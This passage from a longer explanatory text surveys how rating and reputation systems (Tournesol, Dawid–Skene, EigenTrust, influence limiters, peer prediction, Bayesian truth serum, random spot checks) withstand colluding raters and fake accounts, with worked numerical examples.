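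Most users make too few comparisons to meet Mehestan's conditions, so the system adapts the method. It sets the common scale using only the 100 most active users with sufficient trust, then adjusts everyone else's scores to match. It also gives less weight to a user's score for a video when that score is very uncertain.

In the final step, Tournesol uses a regularised version of the 20th percentile, with *L* at 0.1, instead of the median. A video that nearly everyone thinks is good therefore scores higher than one that half the users love and the other half hate.

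This makes suppression easier than promotion. *When large n is not enough* (2015) gives the breakdown point of a quantile *p* as the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is 20% for the 20th percentile. Without regularisation, colluders with 20% of the votes could push a video to the bottom, but pushing one to the top would take more than 80%. An honest 20% who had good reason to object to a video would have the same power to suppress it.

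*L* limits the effect of each unit of voting power, so Tournesol also has to control who gets that power. Users get a full vote if their email address is from an institution that is hard to join under several names, and users can vouch for each other. Other users still get some influence, but for any one video, the total voting power that users receive beyond their trust scores can't exceed 2 plus 10% of the trust-weighted participation.

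If ten fully trusted users have publicly compared a video and 10,000 untrusted fake accounts then do the same, the fake accounts get at most three votes in total. If there are no other untrusted users, they can move the score by at most 0.3 in the final step. A shift of 0.3 could still raise a video's displayed score from 0 to about 29 on Tournesol's scale of −100 to 100.

In simulations, Hoang and colleagues found a trade-off between resilience and accuracy. When most users were trustworthy, a larger *L* gave more accurate scores. The evidence from real use is weaker. Several active Tournesol users thought the system interpreted their comparisons better than before, but the team had not collected feedback systematically.

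*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a mixture of ratings and comparisons by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. A stronger pull towards the default score makes the method more resilient, but it then fits people's answers less closely. The guarantee limits the effect of each rating or comparison, not each person, so a colluder who submits 100 can do up to 100 times as much damage as one who submits one.

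### When honest raters may be a minority

All of these rules depend on colluders having less voting power than honest raters, or at least on a neutral default limiting their influence. On a little-known topic, or on a site where accounts are easy to create, colluders may outnumber everyone else.

An honest majority makes the problem easier even when raters judge few items. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) assumes that most workers make independent errors and that each has a fixed chance of being right. Its method estimates each worker's reliability from how often workers agree with each other, without needing any known correct answers. In each round of estimation, it discards the most extreme estimates before averaging, much as a trimmed mean does with ratings. The method outperformed twelve existing ones in the paper's tests,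 though the researchers had inserted the dishonest workers themselves.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) drops the assumption of an honest majority. In its basic model, *n* raters judge *n* items whose quality lies between 0 and 1, and a manager wants to find the best ones. The manager assigns items to raters at random and evaluates a few items personally. A share α of the raters are reliable, meaning their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

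#### Why the manager has to evaluate some items

If α is below one half, ratings alone can't solve this problem. Suppose 40% of raters are honest and consider articles 1 to 10 the best. Another 40% copy the honest raters' habits exactly, including their typical errors and level of disagreement, but swap the articles so that 11 to 20 get the highest ratings. The two groups' ratings have the same structure, so any calculation that picked the honest group would pick the dishonest one if they exchanged roles.

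The manager can break this symmetry by evaluating a few articles from each list. The manager should do this after the raters have submitted their answers, because colluders who knew in advance which articles the manager would check could rate those honestly and lie about the rest.

#### How the method works

The reliable raters roughly agree on how items rank, so they should form a cluster that contains at least a share α of the crowd. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. If α is 0.2, the manager chooses among at most five clusters, and a modest number of evaluations is enough to tell which one to trust.

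Finding the clusters is harder, because two raters on a large platform have usually rated none of the same items. The method therefore estimates a list of top items for every rater at once. It chooses lists that fit the ratings people gave, but requires the full set to follow only a few patterns. It then compares the lists with the manager's evaluations, averages the best-matching fraction α of them, and converts that average into a final selection.

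Each rater's list of top-rated items has the same maximum length. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top ratings to half of all items would have more influence than an honest person who thought only a tenth deserved them.

#### What the guarantee costs

Let β (beta) be the share of items the manager wants to select, and ε (epsilon) the acceptable shortfall in their average quality. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the method succeeds with 99% probability if, up to constant factors,

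ratings per rater ≥ 1/(β × α³ × ε⁴)

manager's evaluations ≥ log(1/(α × β × ε))/(β × ε²)

Neither number depends on the size of the crowd. A manager with ten million items doesn't have to evaluate more of them than a manager with a hundred thousand.

If 40% of raters are reliable and the manager wants the best tenth of the items with a shortfall of at most 0.1, the manager has to evaluate about 5,500 items and each rater about 1.6 million, assuming the unspecified constants are 1. Halving the share of reliable raters multiplies the raters' work by eight but raises the manager's only to about 6,200 items.

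No person could rate 1.6 million items, so the theorem is better evidence that the problem can be solved in principle than that a platform could solve it this way. Steinhardt and colleagues believe each rater could rate fewer items than the theorem requires. The formula they hope someone will prove would reduce the number to about 900 in this example. The manager's share of the work is already close to the minimum.

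The guarantee also depends on honest raters making independent errors, so it doesn't cover mistakes they share. Because the method defines reliability as agreement with the manager, a biased manager will trust the raters who share that bias.

### Honest minorities lose influence too

An averaging rule that limits colluders without identifying them also limits raters who have good reason to disagree with the majority. Suppose 950 people give the article that wrongly reports a hospital closure a 4 because it looks professional, and 50 residents who know the hospital is open give it a 1. The residents lower the mean by 0.15, to 3.85, which is as much as the news site's 50 friends raised the mean in their case. The median and a trimmed mean that discards 5% or more from each end are both 4, so the only informed ratings don't affect either result.

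A regularised median does no better here, and no choice of *L* can favour the residents over colluders who submit the same ratings. Steinhardt and colleagues' method can rescue an honest minority only if they are reliable across randomly assigned items. The residents know about one hospital and may be no better than anyone else at judging other news.

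## Weighting raters by their past record

A platform that keeps its raters' past answers can give more weight to people who have usually been right. But it seldom knows which answers were right, which is largely why it needs raters.

This problem arose in medicine before it arose online, because patient records contain mistakes and often nobody can look up the true answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rate without knowing the true answers. Their method estimates the answers and the raters' accuracy together, using each estimate to improve the other.

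### Estimating truth and accuracy together

Suppose each rater says whether an article is accurate or inaccurate. The platform can start by assuming that the majority is right about every article, then alternate between two steps:

1. **Estimate each rater's accuracy.** This is the share of the rater's answers that match the current estimate of the truth.
2. **Re-estimate the truth.** A rater with accuracy *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). For each article, multiply together the odds of everyone who said "accurate", then divide by the odds of everyone who said "inaccurate". The result is the odds that the article is accurate.

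A rater who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9, and one who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5, so it takes six 60% raters to outweigh one 90% rater. The second step produces probabilities, so the first step gives raters partial credit when it runs again. If an article is 75% likely to be accurate, a rater who called it accurate gets three quarters of a match. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

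The full method also accounts for how common accurate articles are, as the formula in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) shows. It gives each rater separate error rates for accurate and inaccurate articles, which helps with raters who reject nearly everything.

In the following example, five honest raters judge 20 articles:

| Articles | Raters who judge them wrongly |
|---|---|
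| 1 | A |
| 2 | B |
| 3 to 7 | C |
| 8 to 12 | D |
| 13 to 17 | E |
| 18 | C, D and E |
| 19 and 20 | Nobody |

Raters A and B are each right 95% of the time, and C, D and E are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right about every article except 18.

Measured against the majority, A and B each appear to have made two mistakes, which gives them an accuracy of 90% and odds of 9. C, D and E each appear to have made five, which gives them 75% and odds of 3. On article 18, A and B's answer gets 9 × 9 = 81 and the other answer gets 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The odds are 3 to 1 that A and B are right, so the method chooses their answer over the majority's after one round. Further rounds raise the probability that they are right from 75% to about 97%. Without using any known correct answers, the method arrives at estimated accuracies of 95% for A and B and 69% for the others, very close to the true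 figures.

### Three copies of one opinion

Multiplying the odds is valid only if raters' errors are independent once the truth is known. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and says the model simplifies reality. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model also assumes that nothing about an article except its accuracy affects a rater's answer. The model therefore can't account for a misleading photograph that fools several honest raters at once.

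Colluders can exploit the same assumption. Suppose X, Y and Z join the five honest raters, judge the first 19 articles correctly, and agree to give the wrong answer on article 20, the only one they care about. The majority is now right about all 20 articles, including the last one by five votes to three.

In the first step, A, B, X, Y and Z have an accuracy of 95% and odds of 19, while C, D and E have 70% and odds of 7/3. On article 20, the honest raters' answer gets 19² × (7/3)³, or about 4,586. The colluders' answer gets 19³, or 6,859, so the method assigns it a 60% probability of being right. The colluders' estimated accuracy then rises, the honest raters' falls, and the next round favours the colluders more.

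| Raters | True accuracy | Estimate without colluders | Estimate with colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| C, D and E | 70% | 69% | 65% |
| X, Y and Z | 95% | | 100% |

The method becomes almost certain of a wrong answer that a simple majority vote would have rejected. X, Y and Z are as accurate as A and B over the 20 articles, but the method wrongly treats their three identical answers as three separate pieces of evidence. If the platform counted them as one rater, the honest answer would win by about 240 to 1.

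Agreement alone doesn't identify the colluders, because accurate raters also agree with each other. Shared mistakes are better evidence, but the platform needs trusted evaluations of some articles to find them. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) proves how quickly a version of the method approaches the right answers, but the proof assumes that raters fit the model, so its guarantee doesn't extend to colluders.

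The platform also cannot tell from the pattern of answers alone whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong, because their agreement would look the same if every right answer were wrong and every wrong answer right. It therefore has to assume that most raters do better than chance. *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining verdicts from AI judges, builds this assumption into its version of the method by starting each rater's estimated accuracy at a random value between 0.5 and 1.

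### Trust passed between accounts

A platform can use accounts' ratings of each other instead of comparing raters' answers. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed this for file-sharing networks, where some accounts supplied fake files.

Each account counts its good downloads from another account, subtracts the bad ones, and treats a negative total as zero. It then divides each total by the sum of all its totals, so that every account gives out exactly one unit of trust. Without this division, colluders could give each other enormous scores. An account's overall trust is then

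trust in *j* = sum over all accounts *i* of (trust in *i* × share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*)

The definition is circular because the trust in *i* depends on the trust in other accounts. EigenTrust resolves this by starting with a guess and applying the formula repeatedly. In a simulated network of 1,000 accounts, the values settled in fewer than ten rounds.

Kamvar and colleagues illustrate the result with a person who walks from account to account, choosing each next account according to how much the current one trusts it. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there. If a ring of colluders trusts only its own members, a walker who enters the ring can never leave.

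EigenTrust therefore sends the walker back, with probability *a* at each step, to one of a few *pre-trusted* accounts:

trust in *j* = (1 − *a*) × (the sum above) + *a* × (*j*'s share of the pre-trusted group)

Suppose honest accounts give 1% of their trust to the ring, whose members trust only each other. Without pre-trusted accounts, the ring eventually gets all the trust in the network. If *a* is 0.1 and every pre-trusted account is honest, the ring gets only 8.3%, whether it has two accounts or 2,000, because its share depends on how much trust comes in from outside. That is still about nine times the 0.9% the ring would get if its members gave all their trust to honest accounts.

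In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, when 40% of accounts colluded, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest users who shared bad files by mistake. Without the pre-trusted accounts, colluders greatly increased their trust scores by forming a ring. The researchers suggest choosing very few pre-trusted accounts, such as those of the network's designers, because a single colluder among them would undermine the system.

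### Why a rule needs a starting point

A scoring rule is *symmetric* if it treats no account as special and considers only the pattern of who trusts whom, so that renaming the accounts changes nothing else. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that under any symmetric rule that doesn't give everyone the same score, somebody in some network can move up the ranking by creating fake accounts. A rule that gives everyone the same score resists fakes but is useless.

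The proof works by copying the network. Suppose the owner of a low-ranked account creates one fake account for every real one, with the same trust links between the fakes as between the originals. The fake copy of the top account then has the same position in its half of the network as the real one has in the other half. A symmetric rule must give both the same score, so the owner controls an account that ties for first place. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if an attacker can add only one account.

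The copying trick fails if the rule measures trust from a chosen starting account, because no trust link leads from that account into the copy. One such rule, *maximum flow*, treats each trust link as a pipe with limited capacity and scores an account by the largest amount that could flow to it from the start. Any flow that reaches an attacker's fake accounts must pass through the links that honest accounts gave the attacker. If those links can together carry three units, no fake account can score above three, however the attacker arranges them.

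Loiseau notes that maximum flow protects scores but not rankings. An attacker who can't gain trust may still overtake a rival by cutting links through which the rival received it. *PathRank*, which ranks accounts by the shortest path from the start, also prevents this. If the shortest path to a rival passes through the attacker, the attacker is already closer to the start and ranks higher. However, PathRank ignores every path but the shortest, so an account that 100 people trust may rank no higher than one trusted by a single person near the start.

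Any such rule also depends on who chooses the starting account. Honest people with no links to that account have no reputation, however good their ratings are.

### Influence earned by improving predictions

A platform can also give raters influence according to how much their past ratings have improved its predictions. Resnick and Sami's *influence limiter* does this. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises their 2007 and 2008 work on it. They designed it for predicting whether a particular user will like an item, where that user's later rating shows whether the prediction was right.

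The limiter processes ratings in the order they arrive. Suppose the predicted chance that a user will like an article is 50%, and a new rating would raise it to 60%. If the user likes the article, the rater has reduced the squared error by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If the user dislikes it, the rater has increased the squared error by 0.11, from 0.25 to 0.36.

Before accepting the rating, the limiter compares the worst possible damage with the rater's allowance, which is

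allowance = *c*/*n* + total improvement so far − total damage so far

Here *n* is the number of fake accounts the platform wants to withstand, and *c* is the total damage it will tolerate from them. If a rater's allowance is too small, the limiter reduces the rating's effect. A rater with an allowance of 0.05 could move a prediction of 50% only to about 54.8%. If *c* is 1 and *n* is 1,000, a new account starts with an allowance of 0.001 and could move the same prediction only to 50.1%.

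Each account can do at most *c*/*n* more damage than good, so *n* accounts can do at most *c* of net damage in total. This bound holds whatever share of the raters is honest. The method also handles identical answers better than the Dawid–Skene method does, because if X has already moved a prediction, Y earns nothing by repeating X's rating and leaving the prediction unchanged.

#### What the limiter discards

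Resnick and Sami also measured how much useful information the limiter loses. For each honest rater, the loss over all items is at most on the order of log(*n*/*c*).

The logarithm appears because influence can grow in proportion to itself. Suppose each helpful rating raises a rater's allowance by 10%. With *c* at 1, the rater needs about 73 helpful ratings to grow from 0.001 to 1. If the platform prepares for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, the starting allowance is a thousand times smaller, but the number of helpful ratings needed only doubles, to about 145.

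Resnick and Sami proved that no other method with the same guarantee can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. A platform can't tell a knowledgeable newcomer from a random guesser until both have rated many items, so it must limit the newcomer's influence to limit the guesser's. A system therefore can't withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts and still learn anything from honest raters.

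*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) addresses a different setting, in which users decide whether to deal with each other. It proposes a protocol in which each honest user's worst-case loss doesn't depend on the number of users. This guarantee holds simultaneously for several groups with incompatible tastes.

#### The need for correct answers

The limiter can't update anyone's allowance until the correct answer is known. A user's own rating shows whether they liked an article, but not whether it was accurate, so a platform that collects reliability ratings would need fact-checks or other trusted evaluations. Using the crowd's final score instead would be *consensus-based auditing*, which gives raters influence for agreeing with the outcome and can make minority raters conform, as a later section explains.

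The guarantee also covers only immediate damage. A rating can distort the system's later predictions, and the limiter doesn't count that damage against the rater. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious threat because many recommender systems use well-known formulas, so an attacker can work out a rating's later effects in advance.

### Earning a good name and spending it

X, Y and Z gave 19 honest ratings before they lied. Any record that counts correct answers can reward this behaviour, because one lie barely lowers a high average.

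Kamvar and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network of 73 accounts, 20 of which colluded. The colluders did the most harm when they supplied genuine files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. They gained this influence only by supplying genuine files, which they wanted to keep off the network.

Colluders needed fewer genuine uploads when they divided the work. Some became "spies", who supplied only genuine files and gave all the trust they earned to partners who supplied only fakes. With spies, causing 5,000 fake downloads took about 400 genuine uploads, compared with more than 1,000 when every colluder mixed good and bad files, though the simulation with spies also had twice as many colluders. EigenTrust is vulnerable to this because it assumes that accounts with good files also give honest opinions of other accounts. A platform that ranks raters should therefore be wary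 of giving them the power to vouch for others just because they have a good rating record.

Rare but serious lies are even harder to handle. Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust doesn't address an account that sends a virus once in every hundred files. The influence limiter handles frequent small lies better, because it subtracts the damage a rater does from the influence the rater has earned, but it counts errors on all items equally. A colluder could earn influence on a hundred trivial articles and use it on one about an election. A platform could count errors on important articles more heavily, but it would have to know in advance which articles those are.

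Recent ratings can also count for more than old ones. In 2003, Kamvar and colleagues described eBay as adding up only the last six months of feedback. This limits how long an account can benefit from good ratings, but it also lets bad ratings expire.

### Starting afresh under a new name

If anyone can freely open new accounts, a rater with a bad record can start a new one instead of waiting for the record to expire. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007) call this *whitewashing* in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*. It makes penalties ineffective if they push an account's standing below a newcomer's.

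In their 1999 working paper *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (final version 2001), Friedman and Resnick calculated how much everyone else loses because of this. In their model, people meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fraction α of the people leave and newcomers replace them.

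If names are permanent, people can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round, and the average gain is close to 1. If names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer and expect good treatment. Cooperation can then survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means that they cooperate while established members sometimes cheat them. A new name is no longer attractive because its owner would have to pay again. The average gain is about

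1 − α/(2 − α)

With α at 0.1, this is 0.95, so easily replaced names reduce the possible benefit by about 5%, and newcomers bear the loss. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. In one alternative, players punish everybody after anyone cheats, which works only until somebody makes a mistake.

A platform can make new raters earn influence by giving their ratings little weight at first. The Dawid–Skene method on its own does the opposite, since it gives a new account that has judged one article correctly an estimated accuracy of 100%. A platform can correct this by adding, say, five imaginary right answers and five wrong ones to every record. The newcomer's estimated accuracy is then 6/11, or 55%, and reaches 75% after ten correct answers. This also reduces the influence of an honest newcomer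 with first-hand knowledge of a story, and the story may be over before their ratings gain more weight.

EigenTrust gives newcomers a trust score of zero. To let them earn more, it sends 10% of downloads to accounts with no trust. An attacker can exploit this by creating thousands of throwaway accounts, which supply fake files and leave honest newcomers with almost no chance of being selected. Kamvar and colleagues recommend making each account hard to create.

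#### Fees and single-use identities

If newcomers pay an entry fee, the platform can trust them immediately instead of limiting their influence at first. But a fee high enough to deter rich manipulators may exclude honest people with less money. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich people mind a payment only a hundredth as much as poor people do, so such a fee would keep the poor out altogether.

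"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary gives each person one identifier for a particular site or group of sites, and other users distrust anyone without one. Since people can't replace their identifier, they gain nothing by cheating and trying to return as someone new, and newcomers don't have to be distrusted until they build a good record.

Limiting each person to one identifier doesn't require people to reveal their names to other users, or even to let the intermediary link names to identifiers. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with carbon paper. A person writes an identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that the person hasn't applied before, then signs the unopened envelope so that its signature copies through to the letter. The person then removes the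 signed letter, which proves that its owner is entitled to one identifier without showing who the owner is. Encryption can do the same online.

The intermediary still has to confirm that each applicant is a different person, which is the problem Douceur identified. Someone could also get several identifiers by using other people's real identities, though Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs.

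## Paying raters so that honest rating is their best choice

A permanent identity and a long record discourage lying only if someone eventually finds out which ratings were lies, and that seldom happens with reliability ratings. Honest rating also takes more work, since a rater who looks for evidence may spend several minutes on an article, while one who always clicks "reliable" spends a few seconds.

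Economists have therefore tried paying raters by comparing their answers. The simplest scheme pays raters for agreeing, but a rater who finds a mistake in a respected newspaper's article still expects most others to call the article reliable, so she would earn more by calling it reliable too.

### Peer prediction

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a solution they named *peer prediction*. Their numerical example is about products but works equally well for articles. In the article version, half of all articles are reliable. Raters judge a reliable article "reliable" 85% of the time and an unreliable one "reliable" 45% of the time.

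By Bayes' rule, a rater who finds an article reliable should expect a 71% chance that the next rater will agree. A rater who finds it unreliable should still expect a 54% chance that the next one will say "reliable". If the platform paid raters for agreeing with each other, both would say "reliable".

Peer prediction instead treats each report as a forecast of the next rater's report. Saying "reliable" counts as a forecast of 71%, and saying "unreliable" as one of 54%. The platform pays for the forecast's accuracy using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which people expect to earn the most by giving the forecast they believe. One such rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. These logarithms are negative, so the table adds $2 to each payment, which doesn't affect the incentives.

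| Rater's report | Next rater says "reliable" | Next rater says "unreliable" |
|---|---|---|
| "Reliable" | $1.66 | $0.76 |
| "Unreliable" | $1.38 | $1.23 |

A rater who finds the article unreliable can expect $1.31 for saying so and $1.24 for lying, while one who finds it reliable can expect $1.40 and $1.33. Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, which means nobody gains by lying as long as everybody else is honest.

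But honest rating isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone says "reliable" without reading the article, each rater gets $1.66, and anyone who answers differently gets $1.38. Honest raters average $1.37, so they earn 29 cents less and have to read the article. Everyone always saying "unreliable" is also an equilibrium, though it pays just $1.23.

Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison rater at random after the reports are in, which makes collusion harder to arrange. They also show how to take each rater's payment out of another rater's, so that the group as a whole can't profit. Raters who all agree to approve everything then earn no more than they would by rating honestly, but they still avoid the work of reading.

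The method also depends on the platform knowing how raters expect each other to rate. The residents who know that their hospital is open might expect 95% of other raters to believe the article that says it has closed. With the payments above, a resident could expect $1.61 for calling the article reliable and $1.37 for truthfully calling it unreliable. Miller and colleagues propose letting raters report such private knowledge separately, so that the platform can include it in the forecast.

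### Payments that resist collusion

Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, looked for payments that also make collusion unattractive. They found that the cheapest payments that make honesty an equilibrium reward only unanimous agreement, which is what colluders can most easily produce. Their solution uses at least four raters and pays the most for a report when all but one of the others agree with it. Perfect agreement should not earn the top payment because even a good product sometimes disappoints a customer.

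In the paper's example, 80% of plumbers are good. A good plumber satisfies 90% of clients and a bad one 15%. Four clients report on the same plumber, and two of them may be colluding. A positive report earns $2.20 if exactly two of the other three reports are positive, and $0.94 if all three are. A negative report earns $3.58 if exactly one of the others is positive, and $1.58 if none is. Reports earn nothing in all other cases.

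If the partner reports negatively, a satisfied client in the colluding pair can expect to earn $1.72 for telling the truth and $0.72 for lying. If the partner reports positively, the client can expect $1.14 for the truth and $0.14 for a lie. Honesty pays a dollar more in both cases, provided the two clients outside the pair are honest.

Jurca and Faltings's results depend on who colludes and whether the colluders can share their earnings:

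| Colluders | What payments can achieve |
|---|---|
| All raters, following one common plan | Honesty can be the only equilibrium among such plans |
| All raters, with different roles agreed in advance | Lying equilibria always remain, but payments can ensure that none makes every colluder better off |
| Some raters, who can't share earnings | Honesty can be the colluders' only equilibrium. With at most half of raters colluding, it can often be each one's best choice whatever the others do |
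| One person with several accounts | Reporting the true number of good and bad experiences can pay best, even if only one report comes from someone else |
| All raters, sharing their earnings | Nothing: no payment rule works |

In simulations of 5,000 randomly generated cases, protecting against colluders who couldn't share earnings cost almost nothing extra while they made up less than a third of raters. Above a third, the cost rose steeply. For one person with several accounts, the steep rise began when those accounts made up about half of the raters.

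The result for multiple accounts holds only under restrictive assumptions. Each account must have a genuine experience of the product, but a person who opens 50 accounts has at most one experience to report. The platform must also know roughly how many colluders to expect, and everyone must start with the same beliefs about how common good products are.

### A test with paid workers

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested these payments in an online game with more than 3,000 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. In most versions, players in groups of three or four imagined they were children who had each received a sweet from the same house. There were two kinds of house, which gave out two kinds of sweet in different proportions. Each player privately saw one sweet and reported its kind, truthfully or not, and a clown paid the players by comparing their reports. Groups played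 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of each other's past reports.

Under one peer-prediction payment rule, honest players earned an average of $0.91 a round, while players in a group that all reported the same sweet earned $1.20 or $1.50 each. When coordination paid more than honesty, most players learned to coordinate. Other peer-prediction rules made identical reports unprofitable or unstable, which stopped players from settling on one answer but didn't make them truthful. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth.

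The experiment was unusually favourable to coordination in some ways. Players stayed in the same group and saw what the others had claimed, and the instructions presented false claims as acceptable. Telling the truth also took no effort, whereas a platform may need to pay raters to get them to read. Gao and colleagues limit their warning to cases where honest and strategic reporting take about the same effort. Even so, strangers who couldn't communicate found the profitable lie within a few minutes, and colluders on a real platform can talk to each other beforehand.

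### Subtracting the agreement that proves nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use the fact that most raters judge several items. If two people agree because they both call everything accurate, their answers to other items will reveal the habit. The reward for a shared item is

reward = agreement on the shared item − agreement expected from their answers to other items

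The first term is 1 if the two raters agree and 0 if they don't. The second is the probability that they would agree by chance, which the platform calculates from other items that only one of the two has rated. If one rater calls a share *x* of their other items accurate and the other calls a share *y* of theirs accurate, this probability is *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*).

Suppose 80% of articles are accurate and a careful rater judges any article correctly 80% of the time. Two careful raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Each calls 68% of articles accurate, so they would agree by chance with probability 0.68² + 0.32², or about 0.56. Their average reward is the difference, about 0.12.

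| What both raters do | Agreement | Expected by chance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the article and answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Always say "accurate" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "accurate" at random 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Check the article and report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Say "accurate" if the article helps their party | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Blind agreement now earns nothing, so the platform can pay for effort. If checking an article takes 30 cents' worth of a rater's time, each point of reward has to be worth more than about $2.60. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than careful, honest rating. Reporting the opposite of one's honest rating pays equally well if everyone does it, but even a small chance of being compared with a trustworthy rater rules that out.

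The last row is the one that matters for collusion. It assumes that half of articles help the raters' party, independently of their accuracy. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof does not cover this case because their model assumes that raters who make no effort know nothing about an item. Real raters can see at a glance which side an article favours, or follow a list that somebody has posted. They can then agree perfectly without giving every article the same rating.

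A rater who follows the party earns nothing when the comparison rater is honest, so a small group of colluders gains little if the platform picks the comparison rater at random. In this example, following the party pays more than honesty once about 19% of raters do it.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Rewards based on agreement disadvantage raters who know something that most others don't. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each rater for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Answers score highly when they turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, raters then do best by answering truthfully, even when they think they are in the minority. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that this guarantee requires a very large number of raters per item.

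Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use the same comparison to choose the group's answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted, even if it loses the vote. The idea is that people who know the correct answer often expect others to make the common mistake, while people who make the mistake don't expect others to answer correctly.

The hospital article shows how this rule can select a minority's answer. Suppose 950 people call the article accurate and expect 98% of raters to do the same, while the 50 residents call it inaccurate and expect 90% of raters to call it accurate. On average, raters predict that 97.6% will say "accurate", but only 95% do. "Inaccurate" is therefore more common than predicted, so the rule selects it as the surprisingly popular answer.

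It would do the same for 50 colluders who gave those answers about a hospital that really had closed. Colluders can also use the second question to overturn a much more even vote. Suppose 80% of 950 honest raters correctly call an article accurate and predict, on average, that 75% will. Fifty colluders then vote "inaccurate", which reduces the "accurate" share to 76%. If they gave the same predictions as everyone else, the right answer would still win, because 76% is more than the predicted 75%. If they instead predict that everybody will say "accurate", the average prediction rises to 76.25% and the wrong answer wins. Overturning the same result under majority vote would take more than 570 colluders.

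Using the median prediction would prevent this trick if honest predictions cluster near 75%. But the colluders' votes would still count, and a slightly larger group could win with votes alone.

There is some evidence that the two-question payments make people more candid. Gao and colleagues describe an anonymous survey in which John and colleagues asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. More psychologists admitted to them when the survey used Prelec's scoring than when it didn't. This result is encouraging for sensitive questions, but it is weak evidence about organised raters, because the psychologists were answering about themselves and had no shared aim.

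### Occasional checks against trusted answers

A platform that can afford a few trusted evaluations can use a simpler method. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proposes checking each rating with some probability. The platform pays for a checked rating only if it agrees with the trusted evaluation, and always pays for unchecked ratings. The paper proves that this gives stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction methods, while using fewer trusted evaluations. Trusted evaluations are used here to decide payment, rather than to decide which raters to believe as in the earlier method of Steinhardt and colleagues.

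Usefully, a rater's payment no longer depends on other raters' answers. Fifty people who coordinate to call an article reliable gain nothing if the trusted evaluator calls it unreliable. If raters care only about the payment and the evaluator is usually right, the rule is *strategyproof*, meaning that honest rating is each rater's best choice whatever the others do.

Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed. Their concern is reasonable when the platform can't offer large bonuses. If a careful rater matches the trusted evaluation 80% of the time and a guesser 50%, checking one rating in ten earns the careful rater an average of 3% of the bonus more than the guesser. If careful rating takes 30 cents' worth of effort, the bonus has to be at least $10, or $20 if the platform checks only one rating in twenty. Still, a platform that is worried about collusion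 gets more from a few checks than from a formula that colluders can satisfy by agreeing with each other.

### When lying pays more than the platform does

All these calculations assume that raters have nothing else to gain. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying every payment until the gain from honesty exceeds a rater's outside interest. In their example, honesty was worth about 7 cents more than lying, so overcoming a $5 bribe would require multiplying the differences between payments by more than 70.

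Jurca and Faltings designed their payments to be cheaper. Their scheme for four clients costs about $1.25 per honest report for each dollar that honesty earns a rater over lying. Making honesty worth $5 more than lying would therefore cost about $6.30 per report. The platform doesn't know who has been offered money to lie, so it would have to pay this amount to everyone, or about $6,300 for an item with 1,000 raters. A manipulator could offer 50 of them $5 each for $250. Raising that offer by $1 per rater would cost the manipulator another $50, and matching the increase would cost the platform about $1,250.

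Many manipulators don't need a bribe, because they own the product or want their candidate to win. The hospital's owner might gain thousands of dollars from a false rating that helps sell the company, and would ignore a payment of $6.30.

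## How Community Notes requires agreement across viewpoints

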